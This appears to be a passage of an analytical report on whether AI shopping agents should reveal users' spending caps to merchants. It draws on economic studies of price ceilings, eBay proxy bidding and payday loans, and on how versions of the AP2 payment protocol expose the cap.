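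In this example, the merchant charges $90 when the buyer proves that they value the shoes at no more than $120. A signed cap of $120 would not have the same effect, because someone who values the shoes at $170 could sign one too. The result also depends on buyers refusing any price above their valuation, and a satisficing agent does not do this.

Ali and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could verify that a characteristic such as income or age falls within a range. Income is only a rough guide to what somebody would pay for shoes, so a verified income range would be weaker evidence than the model assumes. Buyers and sellers would also need a way to settle on a pattern of disclosure that helps buyers, because some other patterns possible in the model leave buyers with nothing.

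### Playing one shop against another

When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help the buyer, provided the buyer can choose which seller to tell. Suppose North and South sell different shoes, which cost each shop $60 a pair. Shoppers' tastes range evenly from those who would pay $40 extra for North's pair to those who would pay $40 extra for South's, and every shopper buys one pair or the other. If neither shop knows a shopper's taste, both charge $100.

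In the outcome that Ali and colleagues describe, a shopper who would pay $30 extra for North's shoes tells South about this preference and hides it from North. South cuts its price to $60 to try to win her over. North can infer that she would pay at least $20 extra for its shoes, because someone with a weaker preference would have told both shops, but it doesn't know exactly how much extra. It charges her $80. She gets the shoes she prefers for $20 less than before. A shopper who would pay only $10 extra tells both shops, and North charges her $70.

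North lowers its price because of South's offer, not because of her spending cap. Her agent has to approach both shops to get the lower price.

### Better recommendations and higher prices

Sellers can also use what they learn about a buyer to recommend a more suitable product. Ichihashi (2019), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, studied a buyer who wants good recommendations but knows the seller may use the same information to set the price.

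Suppose a shop with zero costs has two jackets, each equally likely to be worth $100 or $160 to a user, and shows her one of them. With full access to her data, the shop always shows her the jacket she would value more, which has a 75% chance of being worth $160. It earns $120 on average by asking $160, compared with $100 by asking $100, so it asks $160 and she gains nothing.

Suppose she reveals less, so that the shop picks the right jacket only three times in four when one is worth more to her than the other. The chance that the jacket it shows her is worth $160 to her falls to 62.5%. Asking $160 now brings in $100 on average, the same as asking $100. If the shop asks $100, she gains $37.50 on average, even though it sometimes shows her the wrong jacket.

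If the shop promised not to use her data for pricing, she would have no reason to hide anything. The shop would expect this and set both prices at $160 from the start, earning $120 and leaving her with no gain. Ichihashi found that such a promise benefits the seller and hurts the buyer under fairly general conditions, and compared it to the no-haggle policies of some car makers. So a merchant's promise to ignore spending caps when setting prices might do little for buyers if they respond by revealing everything else.

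The model assumes that the user can buy only the product the seller recommends. Ichihashi notes that recommendations would have no role if buyers could evaluate every product themselves. An agent that can read a shop's whole catalogue can nearly do this, so it has less to gain from telling the shop what its user wants.

### Offers that fit a budget

Supporters of agent payments make a more practical argument for sharing a budget. Loeb & Loeb's *The Rise of Agentic Commerce*, a law firm's guide to AP2, suggests that a shopper's agent could tell a merchant's agent her needs and constraints, and the merchant's agent would then put together a custom offer, such as a bike, a helmet and a luggage rack. The guide gives no evidence of how merchants would price such bundles.

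Suppose the three items normally cost $640 together and the user can spend $600. A merchant that knows this might take $40 off or include a cheaper rack, and either would be better for her than no sale. If she can spend $700, a merchant that knows this might include a more expensive rack that she doesn't need.

The agent can often get a suitable offer without revealing the budget. It could ask what the merchant would offer at $500, $600 and $700, and then choose. In another of Loeb & Loeb's examples, the buyer wants a flight and hotel for no more than $700, and the agent can add up prices from airlines and hotels itself. The argument for showing the cap is stronger when the merchant makes something to order. A caterer can't plan a wedding menu without some idea of the price per guest, but a range would usually be enough.

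### When to show the cap

Showing the cap is likely to be better than hiding it when all of the following hold:

- The cap is below the merchant's ordinary price but high enough to cover its costs.
- The merchant sets individual prices, sees the cap before it quotes, and believes that the user will not raise it.
- The agent still refuses a poor offer that falls within the cap.
- The user can afford to miss the purchase, because she can wait or buy elsewhere.

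Suppose a pair of shoes ordinarily sells for $120. A user with a $100 cap loses little by showing it, since her agent could not have paid $120 anyway, while a user with a $200 cap has nothing to gain.

The agent can ask for a quote first and show its cap only if the quote is too high. But a merchant that expected agents to do this could quote everyone a high price, wait for them to reveal their caps, and then lower each agent's price to exactly its cap.

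## Evidence from markets with known or discoverable ceilings

Economists have studied several markets where sellers know or can discover an upper limit on the price. In the 1980s, many US states capped the interest rate on credit cards. Colorado capped the charge on payday loans in 2000, and the US government caps the rent it will subsidize for tenants with housing vouchers. On eBay, a bidder can enter a secret maximum, and the site's software bids for her up to that amount.

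The caps on credit cards and payday loans bind every seller, whereas an agent's spending cap limits only one buyer. The housing and eBay cases are more like a spending cap, because the limit in those cases belongs to whoever is paying.

### Credit cards under state interest ceilings

A legal ceiling can become the usual price for two reasons. Suppose a state caps credit card interest at 18%. If banks would otherwise charge 20%, the cap lowers their rate to 18% and borrowers benefit. Economists call this a binding ceiling. If competition would otherwise keep rates at 15%, the cap can raise them, because each bank can charge 18% in the expectation that the others will too, without discussing it. This is tacit collusion, and 18% is its focal point, a number that stands out enough for people to coordinate on it.

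Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, looked for this second pattern in the US credit card market of the 1980s. Most card issuers in their sample faced a state ceiling, and well over half charged exactly the ceiling rate, according to their 2001 working paper. Some of the ceilings may have been binding, so this alone doesn't show collusion. They therefore used a statistical model that allows for binding ceilings, and found that a statistically significant proportion of issuers also matched ceilings that were not binding. Tacit collusion was common in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as a national market replaced separate state ones.

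In the working paper, collusion within a state was more likely when a few issuers dominated the market or costs were high, and less likely when demand was strong or the ceiling was higher. A high ceiling is probably a poor focal point because it leaves each bank with more to gain by undercutting the others. By the same reasoning, competing shops would find it hard to sustain a $200 limit as the common price for shoes that normally cost $120.

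This kind of test depends on an estimate of what an issuer would have charged without a ceiling, which nobody can observe. If the model underestimates that rate, the test will misclassify a binding ceiling as collusion. Entry patterns give some support to Knittel and Stango's interpretation. More firms entered where the model indicated collusion and fewer where it indicated a binding ceiling, which is consistent with collusion raising profits and binding ceilings reducing them.

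### Payday loans in Colorado

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. A borrower might write a cheque for $350, dated two weeks ahead, and receive $300 in cash. The $50 difference is the finance charge. A law Colorado passed in 2000 limited this charge to 20% of the first $300 lent and 7.5% of the next $200, so a lender could charge at most $60 on a $300 loan.

DeYoung and Phillips (2009), in *Payday Loan Pricing*, studied 35,098 loans made at 610 Colorado stores between July 2000 and December 2006. The data came from state inspectors, who recorded the 30 most recent loans at each store they visited. The share of loans carrying the maximum legal charge rose from 69% in 2000, shortly after the ceiling took effect, to 97% in 2006. The average loan cost $2.58 less than the law allowed in 2000 and $0.36 less in 2006.

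After accounting for differences in the loans, the borrowers' histories, the lenders and the local areas, DeYoung and Phillips still found that a loan made in 2006 was about 34 percentage points more likely to carry the maximum charge than one made in 2000.

Loan prices rose even though the number of licensed lenders in the state more than doubled, from 242 in July 2000 to 525 in April 2005. Until 2003, loans were cheaper in areas with more payday lenders per resident, but that relationship disappeared from 2004 onwards. Similarly, in Diamond's model of shops whose prices buyers can't compare, additional sellers share the customers without lowering the price.

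DeYoung and Phillips considered three explanations other than tacit collusion:

- Demand may have grown by more than their statistical controls captured. They thought this unlikely to have pushed up prices when so many new lenders were opening.
- Lenders may have charged more because borrowers had become riskier. But the share of loans that refinanced an earlier one rose from 39% to 65%, and borrowers who refinanced had already shown that they could keep up their payments.
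- Lenders may have raised prices while they could, expecting a stricter law. In that case, they should also have stopped opening stores.

None of these fits the evidence well. But DeYoung and Phillips did not estimate what lenders would have charged without a ceiling, so they can't separate binding from non-binding ceilings as Knittel and Stango tried to do. They called their evidence circumstantial. *Interest rate caps and implicit collusion* (2013), the published version, still describes the pattern only as "consistent with" implicit collusion.

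Lenders also varied their prices by borrower. After 2003, first-time customers were slightly less likely to pay the maximum, and their discounts were largest where the fewest lenders competed. DeYoung and Phillips suggest that stores were attracting borrowers who would later find it inconvenient to switch. An agent that checks a shop's price only on its first visit could miss a later increase.

### Petrol prices and laboratory markets

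Evidence from other price ceilings is mixed. *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, a post on an economics blog, quotes a study of weekly petrol prices in eight cities in eastern Canada from 1999 to 2007. The researchers compared cities in the Atlantic provinces, where governments introduced ceilings, with cities in Ontario and Quebec, and found that prices were higher under the ceilings. The ceilings could have acted as focal points for sellers' prices, but the researchers said they could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms. Provinces where prices were already rising may also have been more likely to introduce ceilings.

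Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the sellers' costs and the buyers' demand, and so knows what the price would be without a ceiling. *Collusion through price ceilings?* describes an experiment designed to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible, after earlier experiments had failed to find one. It also found no such effect. Collusion was as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and prices were close to what economists would expect if each seller maximized its own profit given the others' prices.

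The laboratory result is a good reason not to assume that prices will move toward a ceiling just because it is visible. But it doesn't rule out the explanation for Colorado, where prices took six years to converge and lenders could watch one another throughout.

A legal price ceiling can coordinate sellers' prices because all the sellers know it and know that their rivals do. One user's private limit can't do that. But if a popular shopping app suggested a $200 limit to everyone who bought shoes, merchants would soon learn the number, and it could coordinate their prices in much the same way.

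### Housing vouchers and rents

US housing vouchers offer a closer comparison with an agent that accepts any price within its cap. A family with a voucher rents from a private landlord and typically pays 30% of its income toward rent. The local housing authority pays the rest, up to a rent ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is $800 a month and the family's share is $250. If the landlord raises the rent from $700 to $750, the family still pays $250 and the authority pays the extra $50. The family has no financial reason to object until the rent passes $800. Landlords can estimate the ceiling because the government publishes the "Fair Market Rents" that housing authorities base it on.

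Collinson and Ganong (2018) report in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* that the average home in the housing voucher programme cost $601 a month including utilities in 2004, when the average ceiling was $618. Landlords could have been overcharging, but families also have good reason to look for the best home their voucher will cover, and better homes cost more. Collinson and Ganong therefore studied what happened to rents when the ceiling changed for reasons that had little to do with the homes.

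In 2005, the government used data from the 2000 census to correct errors that had built up over years of updating its rent figures with rough regional estimates. The figure for a two-bedroom home rose by 22% in Rhode Island and fell by 11% in Greater Boston. Collinson and Ganong used records covering every household in the voucher programme to track rents until 2010, and found that each extra $1 on the ceiling raised rents by $0.46. The quality of the homes and neighbourhoods, judged by the age, type and size of the homes and by local rents, rose by only $0.05.

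In 2001, the government also raised its rent figures in 39 metropolitan areas, hoping to help families move to better neighbourhoods. Voucher ceilings there rose by an average of 11%. For this period, Collinson and Ganong had survey answers from more than 300,000 voucher households, including on heating breakdowns, mould and cockroaches. Each extra $1 on the ceiling raised rents by $0.47, with no statistically significant improvement in measured quality.

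The main alternative explanation is that landlords used the extra money for improvements that the data missed. Collinson and Ganong accept that this may explain some of the increase but doubt that it explains all of it, because a landlord who improved a home would probably have changed something the survey asked about.

When Collinson and Ganong looked only at the roughly 800,000 homes that voucher tenants occupied continuously, rents rose $0.15 for each $1 increase in the ceiling, instead of $0.46. One possible reason is that housing authorities have to check whether a rent is reasonable compared with similar homes, which is easiest when they already know the home's previous rent. Some of the difference may also come from families who moved to more expensive homes with advantages that the data don't capture.

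In 2011, the government replaced the single ceiling for the Dallas area with a separate one for each ZIP code. Ceilings rose by up to 30% in expensive areas and fell by up to 20% in cheap ones. Rents moved in the same direction as the ceilings, by $0.57 for each $1. Part of this reflects families renting different buildings, since building quality moved by $0.19 for each $1.

Families who moved in Dallas went to noticeably better neighbourhoods, with the biggest improvement in violent crime, and the change cost the government nothing overall. A ceiling that followed local prices gave landlords in cheap areas less room to raise rents and gave families in expensive areas enough to pay for a home. A user who sets one generous cap for all her purchases is much like Dallas before 2011, when the ceiling did not follow local prices.

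The comparison with a shopping agent is limited because the voucher family doesn't pay the extra rent, while a user pays every dollar her agent spends. Her agent will behave like the family only if its designers or her instructions give it no reason to prefer a price of $120 to one of $200.

### eBay's secret maximum

An eBay bidder enters the most she will pay, and eBay's proxy bidding system raises her bid, up to that maximum, only as far as needed to keep her in the lead. Other people see the current price but not her maximum.

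*Proxy Bidding Leaks Information* (2013), a blog post, describes an auction that starts at $1. The first bidder enters a maximum of $5, but the price rises to only $1.10. A second bidder then enters $3.50, and the software raises the price to $3.60, with the first bidder still ahead. Just before the auction ends, a third bidder enters $7 and wins for $5.10. The final price reveals the first bidder's $5 maximum but not the winner's $7 maximum.

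A seller can use this behaviour to find a bidder's maximum by bidding on his own item from another account. This is called shill bidding. Suppose a collector enters a maximum of $50 for a camera, the highest rival bid is $30, and the smallest step between bids is $1. The collector is winning at $31. The seller could then do the following:

1. He bids $40 under a false name. The software outbids him on the collector's behalf, and the price becomes $41. He now knows that her maximum is at least $41.
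2. He bids $45, and the price becomes $46.
3. He bids $49.50. A full step above this would be $50.50, but the software cannot go past $50, so the price becomes $50. The short step tells him that he has found her maximum.
4. He stops bidding. If nobody else bids, the collector wins the camera and pays $50 instead of $31.

The seller risks bidding too high. If he had bid $51, he would have won his own camera and might have lost the sale. He can reduce that risk if he can guess where bidders tend to stop, such as at $50 or another round number.

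Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, call this kind of strategy "Discover-and-Stop". They argue that eBay's proxy system and the predictability of other people's bids make it unnecessarily effective. They estimate that sellers or their accomplices place 1.39% of all eBay bids this way. They also imitated the strategy in real auctions and found some evidence that it worked, according to the abstract quoted in *Is eBay rigged?*, a blog post.

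The 1.39% is a share of bids, and several of those bids may come from the same auction, so it doesn't show how many buyers overpaid. It is also an estimate, since sellers try to hide the practice and an honest bidder who raises her offer in small steps and then gives up can produce a similar bidding pattern.

The figure suggests that the practice was uncommon, even though the software made it easy. But eBay may have had little financial reason to prevent it, since in Engelberg and Williams's model it earns more when sellers use shill bids. A company that runs both a shopping agent and a marketplace could face a similar conflict of interest if it takes a percentage of each sale.

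The platform's rules can affect prices even if every bidder is honest. *The Effects of Proxy Bidding and Minimum Bid Increments within eBay Auctions*, by Rogers, David and colleagues, analysed auctions with two bidders whose valuations are private and independent, and showed that a particular minimum bid increment brings in the most revenue.

Proxy bidding closely matches the exploitation argument. The software will buy at any price up to the bidder's maximum, and only the winner pays. The seller doesn't know the maximum at first but can discover it before the sale is final. The software keeps bidding without checking whether other sellers offer the same item for less.

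A spending cap set above what an item is worth to the user could cost her more than a maximum bid would. If the collector entered a maximum bid of $50 because the camera was worth $50 to her, a shill bidder who drives the price to $50 eliminates her gain but leaves her no worse off than if she had bought nothing. Someone who signs a $200 cap for shoes worth $150 to her could lose $50 if the merchant charges the full $200.

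A shopping agent also has the advantage that it can leave and buy elsewhere, while eBay's software has to respond to each new bid until it reaches the maximum.

### How far prices moved

The cases match different parts of the argument that a known cap becomes the price.

| Market | Do sellers know the limit in time? | Does the buyer accept any price within it? | Can sellers charge this buyer a separate price? | What else limits the price? | What happened to prices |
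|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Yes | No | Not needed, since all sellers share the ceiling | Competition, especially later in the 1980s | Well over half of issuers charged the ceiling rate |
| Payday loans | Yes | No | Yes, through small first-time discounts | Competition, until about 2003 | Loans at the maximum rose from 69% to 97% |
| Housing vouchers | Yes | Mostly | Yes, subject to approval | Checks against similar rents | Rents rose by about half of each increase in the ceiling |
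| eBay | Only by placing bids | Yes | Yes | The risk of outbidding the buyer | A successful shill bid takes the price to the maximum |

Prices came closest to the limit in Colorado, but the voucher results are more useful for judging spending caps because they measure how prices respond when a payer's limit changes, and the tenants had little reason to care about the price. Rents still rose by only about half as much as the ceiling, and by much less for homes that voucher tenants already occupied. A merchant facing a satisficing agent might raise prices by more, because payment protocols such as AP2 don't require anyone to check whether the price is reasonable.

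None of these studies examines a buyer who tells a single shop what she can spend. The closest evidence that a low limit can help the person paying comes from Dallas, where rents fell in ZIP codes where ceilings were cut. Landlords there knew that the housing authority would not pay more, and Schelling's house buyer tried to use his bet to put the seller in the same position.

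## Which payment protocols show the merchant the cap

Landlords could estimate the voucher ceiling because the US government publishes the figures behind it. Nobody publishes users' spending caps, so what a merchant can read depends on the payment protocol and on which company runs each part of it. Four questions help to work out how exposed a cap is:

- Where is the cap written?
- Who receives it?
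- Do they receive it before or after the merchant fixes the price?
- Who decides the final charge?

Whether the merchant sees the cap depends on which of the two published versions of AP2 is used. In version 0.1, the merchant's agent received the user's instructions before it priced the order. In version 0.2, the cap goes to the credential provider after the merchant has signed a price. A merchant can still learn the cap under version 0.2 if it also handles another part of the purchase, and in one arrangement it learns the cap before setting the price.

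### Early AP2 sent the instructions before the price

Version 0.1 of AP2 recorded what the user wanted in a document called the Intent Mandate. It could list products or product categories, refund terms, acceptable payment methods and an expiry time. It also included a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language.

The published flow is for a user who is present. Leaving out the delivery address and the choice of card, it runs like this:

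1. The user tells her agent what she wants.
2. The agent writes an Intent Mandate, and she confirms it.
3. The agent sends the Intent Mandate to the merchant's agent.
4. The merchant's agent builds a cart with a price, and the merchant signs it.
5. The user sees the signed cart and approves the purchase.
6. The agent sends the credential provider a separate Payment Mandate, which contains the cart total.

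If the user asked for red shoes under $200, the merchant's agent would have the $200 figure in the third step and could use it in the fourth. The user could still refuse the price in the fifth. Version 0.1 also outlined how a purchase would work when the user is absent, but left full support for this to a later release. The user would sign the Intent Mandate in advance, and the merchant would receive it to decide whether it could meet her request.

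The merchant could read the user's spending cap and had a reason to exploit it. The credential provider was best placed to enforce the cap but could not read it, because it received the Payment Mandate but not the Intent Mandate. It could confirm that the user had approved $120 for a pair of shoes, but not whether $120 was within a limit she had stated earlier.

One of AP2's stated aims was to protect the content of users' conversations with their agents, but the merchant received the prompt playback, which paraphrased part of the conversation.

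### A limit with no field of its own

AP2's published sample Intent Mandate has no price field. Its description reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The lists of merchants and products are empty, the shoes must be refundable, and a setting lets the agent buy without showing the user the cart.

According to comments in docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a code library for early AP2, an empty list of merchants or products means that any merchant or product is allowed. Taken literally, the sample lets the agent buy any refundable red shoes in the user's size at any price. In the sample reply, the merchant offers a pair for $120.

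A user who wanted a limit would have had to put it in the description. The merchant's language model could read "under $200" there as easily as a person could. Ordinary payment software could not reliably enforce the limit, because it would have to interpret a sentence and determine, for example, whether the $200 included delivery.

The sample shopping agent may well have collected a budget, since price is an obvious thing to ask about. Chiao quotes its instructions, which tell it to ask the user clarifying questions one at a time until it fully understands what she needs, and to help her write an Intent Mandate.

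Developers could also add their own price field, but not every merchant's software would read it. A test in the docs.rs library shows that the library silently ignores fields it does not recognise, so it would probably ignore a custom `max_price` field. Version 0.2, by contrast, requires software to treat any unknown constraint in a mandate as failed.

In a demonstration by the company Proof, a user asks for a four-season backpacking tent under $500. The AP2 Intent Mandate records 500 US dollars as a separate value and repeats "under $500" in a summary of her request. To hide the cap from the merchant, the software would have to hide both the value and the summary.

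### What merchants could do with the instructions

In AP2's concert example, the user wants two tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000, and the merchant finds three types of seat that fit. AP2 lets the merchant decide whether to ask the user to come back and choose or to sell her the cheapest seats that meet her criteria.

Suppose the three pairs of tickets cost $600, $800 and $980. The merchant could defend selling her the $980 pair, since she asked to be near the stage and set a budget of $1,000, or the $600 pair if those seats were reasonably close. A merchant that had not yet published its prices could also charge $980 for the seats it had planned to sell for $800. The Intent Mandate would not help her show that anything was wrong, because all these prices are within her budget.

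Some of this disclosure was deliberate. In another of AP2's examples, a user wants a jacket in green, which is out of stock, and tells her agent she would pay up to 20% more for it. The merchant's agent reads this in the signed mandate, looks for a returned jacket or arranges a special order, and makes a higher-priced offer.

The user has told the merchant that she would pay $180 for a jacket that might normally cost $150. If the merchant has to place a special order that costs it an extra $25, a higher price is reasonable, and she gets a jacket she could not otherwise have bought. But if the merchant finds a green jacket in the stockroom, it can still ask for $180. She can't tell which happened, but because she is present, she can at least refuse.

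In early AP2, the merchant's agent also had to collect all "payment-impacting information" before it could commit to a price by issuing a cart for payment. AP2 defined this information as anything from the client that changes the cart and therefore the price, and gave the example of a delivery address, which affects shipping costs. A spending cap would also fit the definition if the merchant used it to set the price.

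### A proposal to keep the mandate private

One proposal to AP2's developers was to stop sending the Intent Mandate to merchants. The shopping agent would instead send each merchant an ordinary product query. The merchant would reply with a signed cart, and the agent would check the cart against the mandate itself.

The first was responsibility for disputed orders. A merchant with a copy of the user's instructions can argue that the order complied with them. According to the proposal, merchants should not interpret what users meant.

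It would also be easier to separate disputes over the agent's conduct from disputes with the merchant. The user would complain to the company behind the agent if the agent ignored her instructions, and the signed cart would be the evidence if the merchant failed to deliver what it had promised.

The last reason was privacy. Developers had already discussed the risk that merchants could track a user by recognising her signature on different mandates. Anonymous credentials, which let someone prove a fact without identifying herself, could prevent that, but each merchant would still read her description of what she wanted, including any budget in it.

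The proposal also answered three objections:

- **Merchants need context to make good offers.** The agent can pass on selected requirements, such as the type of product, the price range and the delivery date.
- **The mandate proves that the agent has permission to shop.** A smaller proof could show that a valid mandate exists without revealing its contents.
- **Disputes require a complete chain of evidence.** The evidence would still exist, but different companies would hold different parts of it.

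The reply about context is flawed for spending caps because a price range includes a maximum. An agent that asks for shoes between $100 and $200 has revealed the $200 maximum. It would do better to ask for every pair of red shoes in the user's size and filter the results by price itself.

The proposal also relies on the shopping agent to check the cart, and an agent tricked by an attacker into choosing a bad cart might also approve it. Version 0.2 normally hides the cap from the merchant, but it has the credential provider do the check instead of the shopping agent.

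### Version 0.2 gives the merchant the items and not the limit

In version 0.2 of AP2, the mandate that the merchant verifies has no price limit. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two constraints for it, one listing the merchants the agent may use and the other listing the items it may buy.

In one example, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and a particular pair of socks. A checkout with the red shoes and the socks passes, but one with both pairs of shoes or only the socks fails. The quantities have to match exactly, which also rules out extras such as a cleaning kit.

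These constraints don't include a free-text description. The user's software identifies each item by a product code, which leaves no obvious place for a phrase like "shoes under $200". If the user hasn't chosen a specific product, the merchant can ask her to come back and confirm.

The agent can hide the blue style from the merchant when it buys the red one, just as it can hide the name of a rival shop. The merchant then doesn't learn that the shopper would have been just as happy with the blue pair, which might be cheaper elsewhere.

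The open Payment Mandate contains both the cap and the hash that links the two open mandates, so the merchant doesn't receive even a hash of that document. If the merchant and the payment companies are separate, and the merchant can't read what passes between them, it has to set its price without seeing the cap.

### What travels inside the payment token

The merchant handles the payment token even when another company processes the payment. Whether the merchant can read the cap depends on what the token contains.

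The core rules of AP2 require the processor to verify that the token is for this checkout. They suggest putting the closed Payment Mandate inside the token as one way to do this. That would reveal nothing new to the merchant, because the closed mandate contains the $199 price, not the $200 cap.

For purchases by an absent user, though, AP2's example flow has the processor verify the "Payment Mandates" in the token. The plural suggests that the token includes the open mandate as well as the closed one. The example isn't binding, but there is a technical reason to include both. The agent signed the closed mandate with its own key, and the user approved that key in the open mandate, so a processor needs the open mandate to check the user's approval for itself.

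AP2's sample open mandate puts the agent's key and the $200 cap in the same disclosure, so a processor that reads the key also reads the cap.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires selective disclosure when a mandate's constraints contain information that isn't relevant to the purchase. This doesn't hide the cap from anyone who has to check it, since the cap is relevant to them. The same page requires the credential provider to verify the final Payment Mandate before releasing the token, but has no rule about encrypting the token while the merchant has it.

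Version 0.1 of AP2 named payload encryption as one of its main privacy measures. The same passage in the manual for version 0.2 names selective disclosure instead. Unlike selective disclosure, encryption prevents a company that carries a message from reading it. If the processor needs the cap but the merchant does not, the cap would need to be encrypted.

A credential provider could also keep the cap private by issuing a token that is only a random reference number, as card companies often do, or one that contains only the closed mandate. The processor would then have to trust the credential provider that the payment was within the cap. This may be an acceptable tradeoff, since the credential provider has already checked.

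### Two mandates under one signature

Software can also reveal the cap to the merchant by signing the Checkout Mandate and Payment Mandate together. AP2 lets an agent ask the user to approve several mandates in one request. In its example, the user approves both mandates for a $150 pet rabbit, and the user's wallet returns them as one signed credential.

The text of both mandates is readable in the request. This is harmless for the rabbit, because the user is present and the only amount in them is the price, which the merchant already knows.

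If a developer copied this layout for open mandates with a $200 limit, the agent would have to send the merchant the limit. The merchant has to verify the user's signature on the Checkout Mandate, and the signature covers everything in the credential, so the agent could not remove the Payment Mandate, which contains the limit, without invalidating the signature.

The samples for absent users avoid this by hashing each mandate in full before anyone signs it. The agent can then send the merchant the text of the Checkout Mandate and withhold that of the Payment Mandate, even if both mandates share a signature. Under AP2's privacy rules, agents are to reveal only what each recipient needs, but they can do so only if the software hashed the mandates separately.

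### Merchants that process their own payments

Many of these precautions stop working if the merchant is also the processor. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* lists a combined merchant and processor as a normal way to set up the merchant's role. Such a merchant can read the cap in any token that contains the open Payment Mandate, even if the credential provider encrypts the token, because the merchant is the intended recipient.

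The merchant reads it only after signing the checkout, but it could then decline the payment and quote again:

1. The merchant signs a checkout for the shoes at $120.
2. The agent obtains a token and sends it to the merchant, whose payment department finds the $200 limit in it.
3. The merchant rejects the payment and sends an error receipt.
4. It signs a new checkout at $195.
5. The agent, which is free to use the open mandate again after a rejection, accepts the new price.

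An agent that remembered the $120 price would treat the increase as suspicious and could leave, but one that accepts any price within the cap would pay $75 more. The rejected payment would leave a signed record, and if a merchant did this often, investigators could look for the pattern.

Repeat purchases make it easier for a merchant to raise its price to the limit. Suppose a user lets her agent buy contact lenses once a month for a year, with a limit of $80 per order, and the usual price is $50. The merchant charges $50 for the first order and sees the limit. If it charges $80 for the remaining 11, she pays $330 more than she would have at $50.

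A limit on total spending reduces the extra cost. If the same mandate also has a $700 budget, $650 is left after the first order. A merchant that charges the same whole-dollar price for each of the other 11 orders can then charge at most $59, and the extra cost falls from $330 to $99. The merchant could charge more in some months, but it would then have to charge less in others or lose orders.

A short expiry time also helps, because an expired cap is less useful to the merchant. Even so, a user who signed for $80 last year may well sign for $80 again. AP2 also recommends notifying users about what their agents are doing. A user who received a message each month would at least see the price jump from $50 to $80.

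### Merchants that hold the customer's card

A merchant can also be the credential provider. Large shops already store customers' cards, and AP2 gives a merchant's own store of payment instruments as an example of a credential provider. A credential provider needs the cap to check a payment, so neither selective disclosure nor encryption can hide the cap from such a merchant.

The merchant would still see the cap only after signing a checkout, but it would also be responsible for enforcing a limit that reduces its own income. If it let through a payment above the cap, the signed mandates would show this in a dispute, but they would show no violation if it used the cap to set a price just below the limit.

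Version 0.1 similarly allowed a merchant to declare that it already had the user's payment details on file, in which case the shopping agent might not need a separate credential provider.

The user can avoid this by paying through an independent wallet, even at a shop that has saved her card. She might have to give up benefits that work only with the saved card, such as store credit or loyalty points.

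### Merchants that supply the shopping agent

The cap is most exposed when a retailer supplies the shopping agent, as AP2 allows. The retailer's software then drafts the Payment Mandate and has access to the cap before the user signs the mandate, so no other company has to leak it.

The retailer can then set the price knowing the cap, so version 0.2 is no more private than version 0.1. The retailer could keep its agent's data from its pricing department, but a user can't tell from the signed documents whether it does.

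An independent agent knows the cap just as early, since it has to write the cap down for the user to approve, but it does not set the price. AP2 does not cover most of the conversation between such an agent and a merchant, so what the agent might tell the merchant while it shops is a separate question.

### One processor for many shops

A separate processor protects an individual user fairly well, but it may see the caps of people who shop at thousands of merchants. It could learn that most users of a shopping app sign mandates with a $200 cap when they buy running shoes. A merchant with that information could set its price accordingly without seeing anyone's mandate. In the earlier example of a shop with 100 customers, the shop's best single price rose from $120 to $200 once 40 of them used agents that would pay any price up to a typical $200 cap.

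AP2 does not prevent a processor from selling such figures. It notes that companies could share mandates, or information from them, with other parties under separate agreements, and treats this as outside its scope. Contracts and privacy law may restrict such sales, but averages are harder to restrict than individual records because they don't identify anyone.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that AP2 is designed to work with, could help a merchant apply the average to the right customers. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the merchant looks up the profile of the agent's platform to find out whether both sides support mandates. If they do, the merchant must sign every checkout it returns and refuse to complete an order without a Checkout Mandate. None of these steps requires the cap, but the merchant may learn which platform the agent comes from before it sends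 a price.

### Who decides the final charge

The merchant proposes the price in both versions of AP2, and the cap only determines which prices the payment system will reject.

A user who is present gives the final approval, but this protects her only if she reads the screen carefully. *AP2 Human-Present*, a report of a flaw in early AP2, describes how a user might approve a cart and a Payment Mandate without noticing that their amounts differ. For example, the cart might come to $120 when the agent had written $150 in the Payment Mandate. The sample software could then proceed with the $150, because the specification did not clearly require anyone to compare the Payment Mandate with the cart.

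In version 0.2, a hash links the payment to the checkout, but a matching hash does not by itself show that the two amounts are equal. The listed checks do not explicitly include comparing the amounts, though a processor that knows both can easily do so. If nobody compares them, the cap still limits the loss.

When the user is absent, the agent signs the closed mandates for an exact amount. A merchant that has received approval for $120 therefore needs a new checkout and a new signature from the agent to charge $200, even if the open mandate allows that much.

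A user who already knows the price can do without a cap. An open Payment Mandate may contain any field from a closed one, including the exact amount, and the verifier must check that the amount has not changed. If the user signs for exactly $120, a merchant that reads the mandate learns only the price it has already quoted. However, the purchase fails if the bill is even $1 higher or lower.

The arrangements compare as follows.

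| Arrangement | Where the cap is written | Does the merchant receive it? | Before or after the price? | Who decides the final charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AP2, user present | In the description, if the user states one | Yes | Before | The merchant proposes it and the user approves |
| Early AP2, user absent (outline only) | In the description, if the user states one | Yes | Before | The merchant, unless it asks the user to return |
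| Version 0.2, separate companies | Open Payment Mandate | Only if it can read the cap in the token | After | The merchant proposes it and the agent accepts, within the cap |
| Version 0.2, merchant processes payments | Open Payment Mandate | Yes, if the token contains the open mandate | After, but in time for the next order | As above |
| Version 0.2, merchant is the credential provider | Open Payment Mandate | Yes | After, but in time for the next order | As above |
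| Version 0.2, merchant supplies the agent | Open Payment Mandate | Yes | Before | The merchant proposes it and its own agent accepts, within the cap |

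## What AI buying agents reveal about their budgets

Even if a payment protocol hides the cap from the merchant, the shopping agent can disclose it by stating the number. The agent may also reveal roughly what the user would pay through the products it asks about and how it reacts to prices. Keeping the cap secret benefits the user little if the agent accepts a price close to it when a cheaper offer was available.

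Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which language models bargain with one another. In one experiment, agents traded real belongings for real money, but the buyers and sellers all worked for the same company. None of these studies involved an agent buying from an ordinary shop.

### Stating the number

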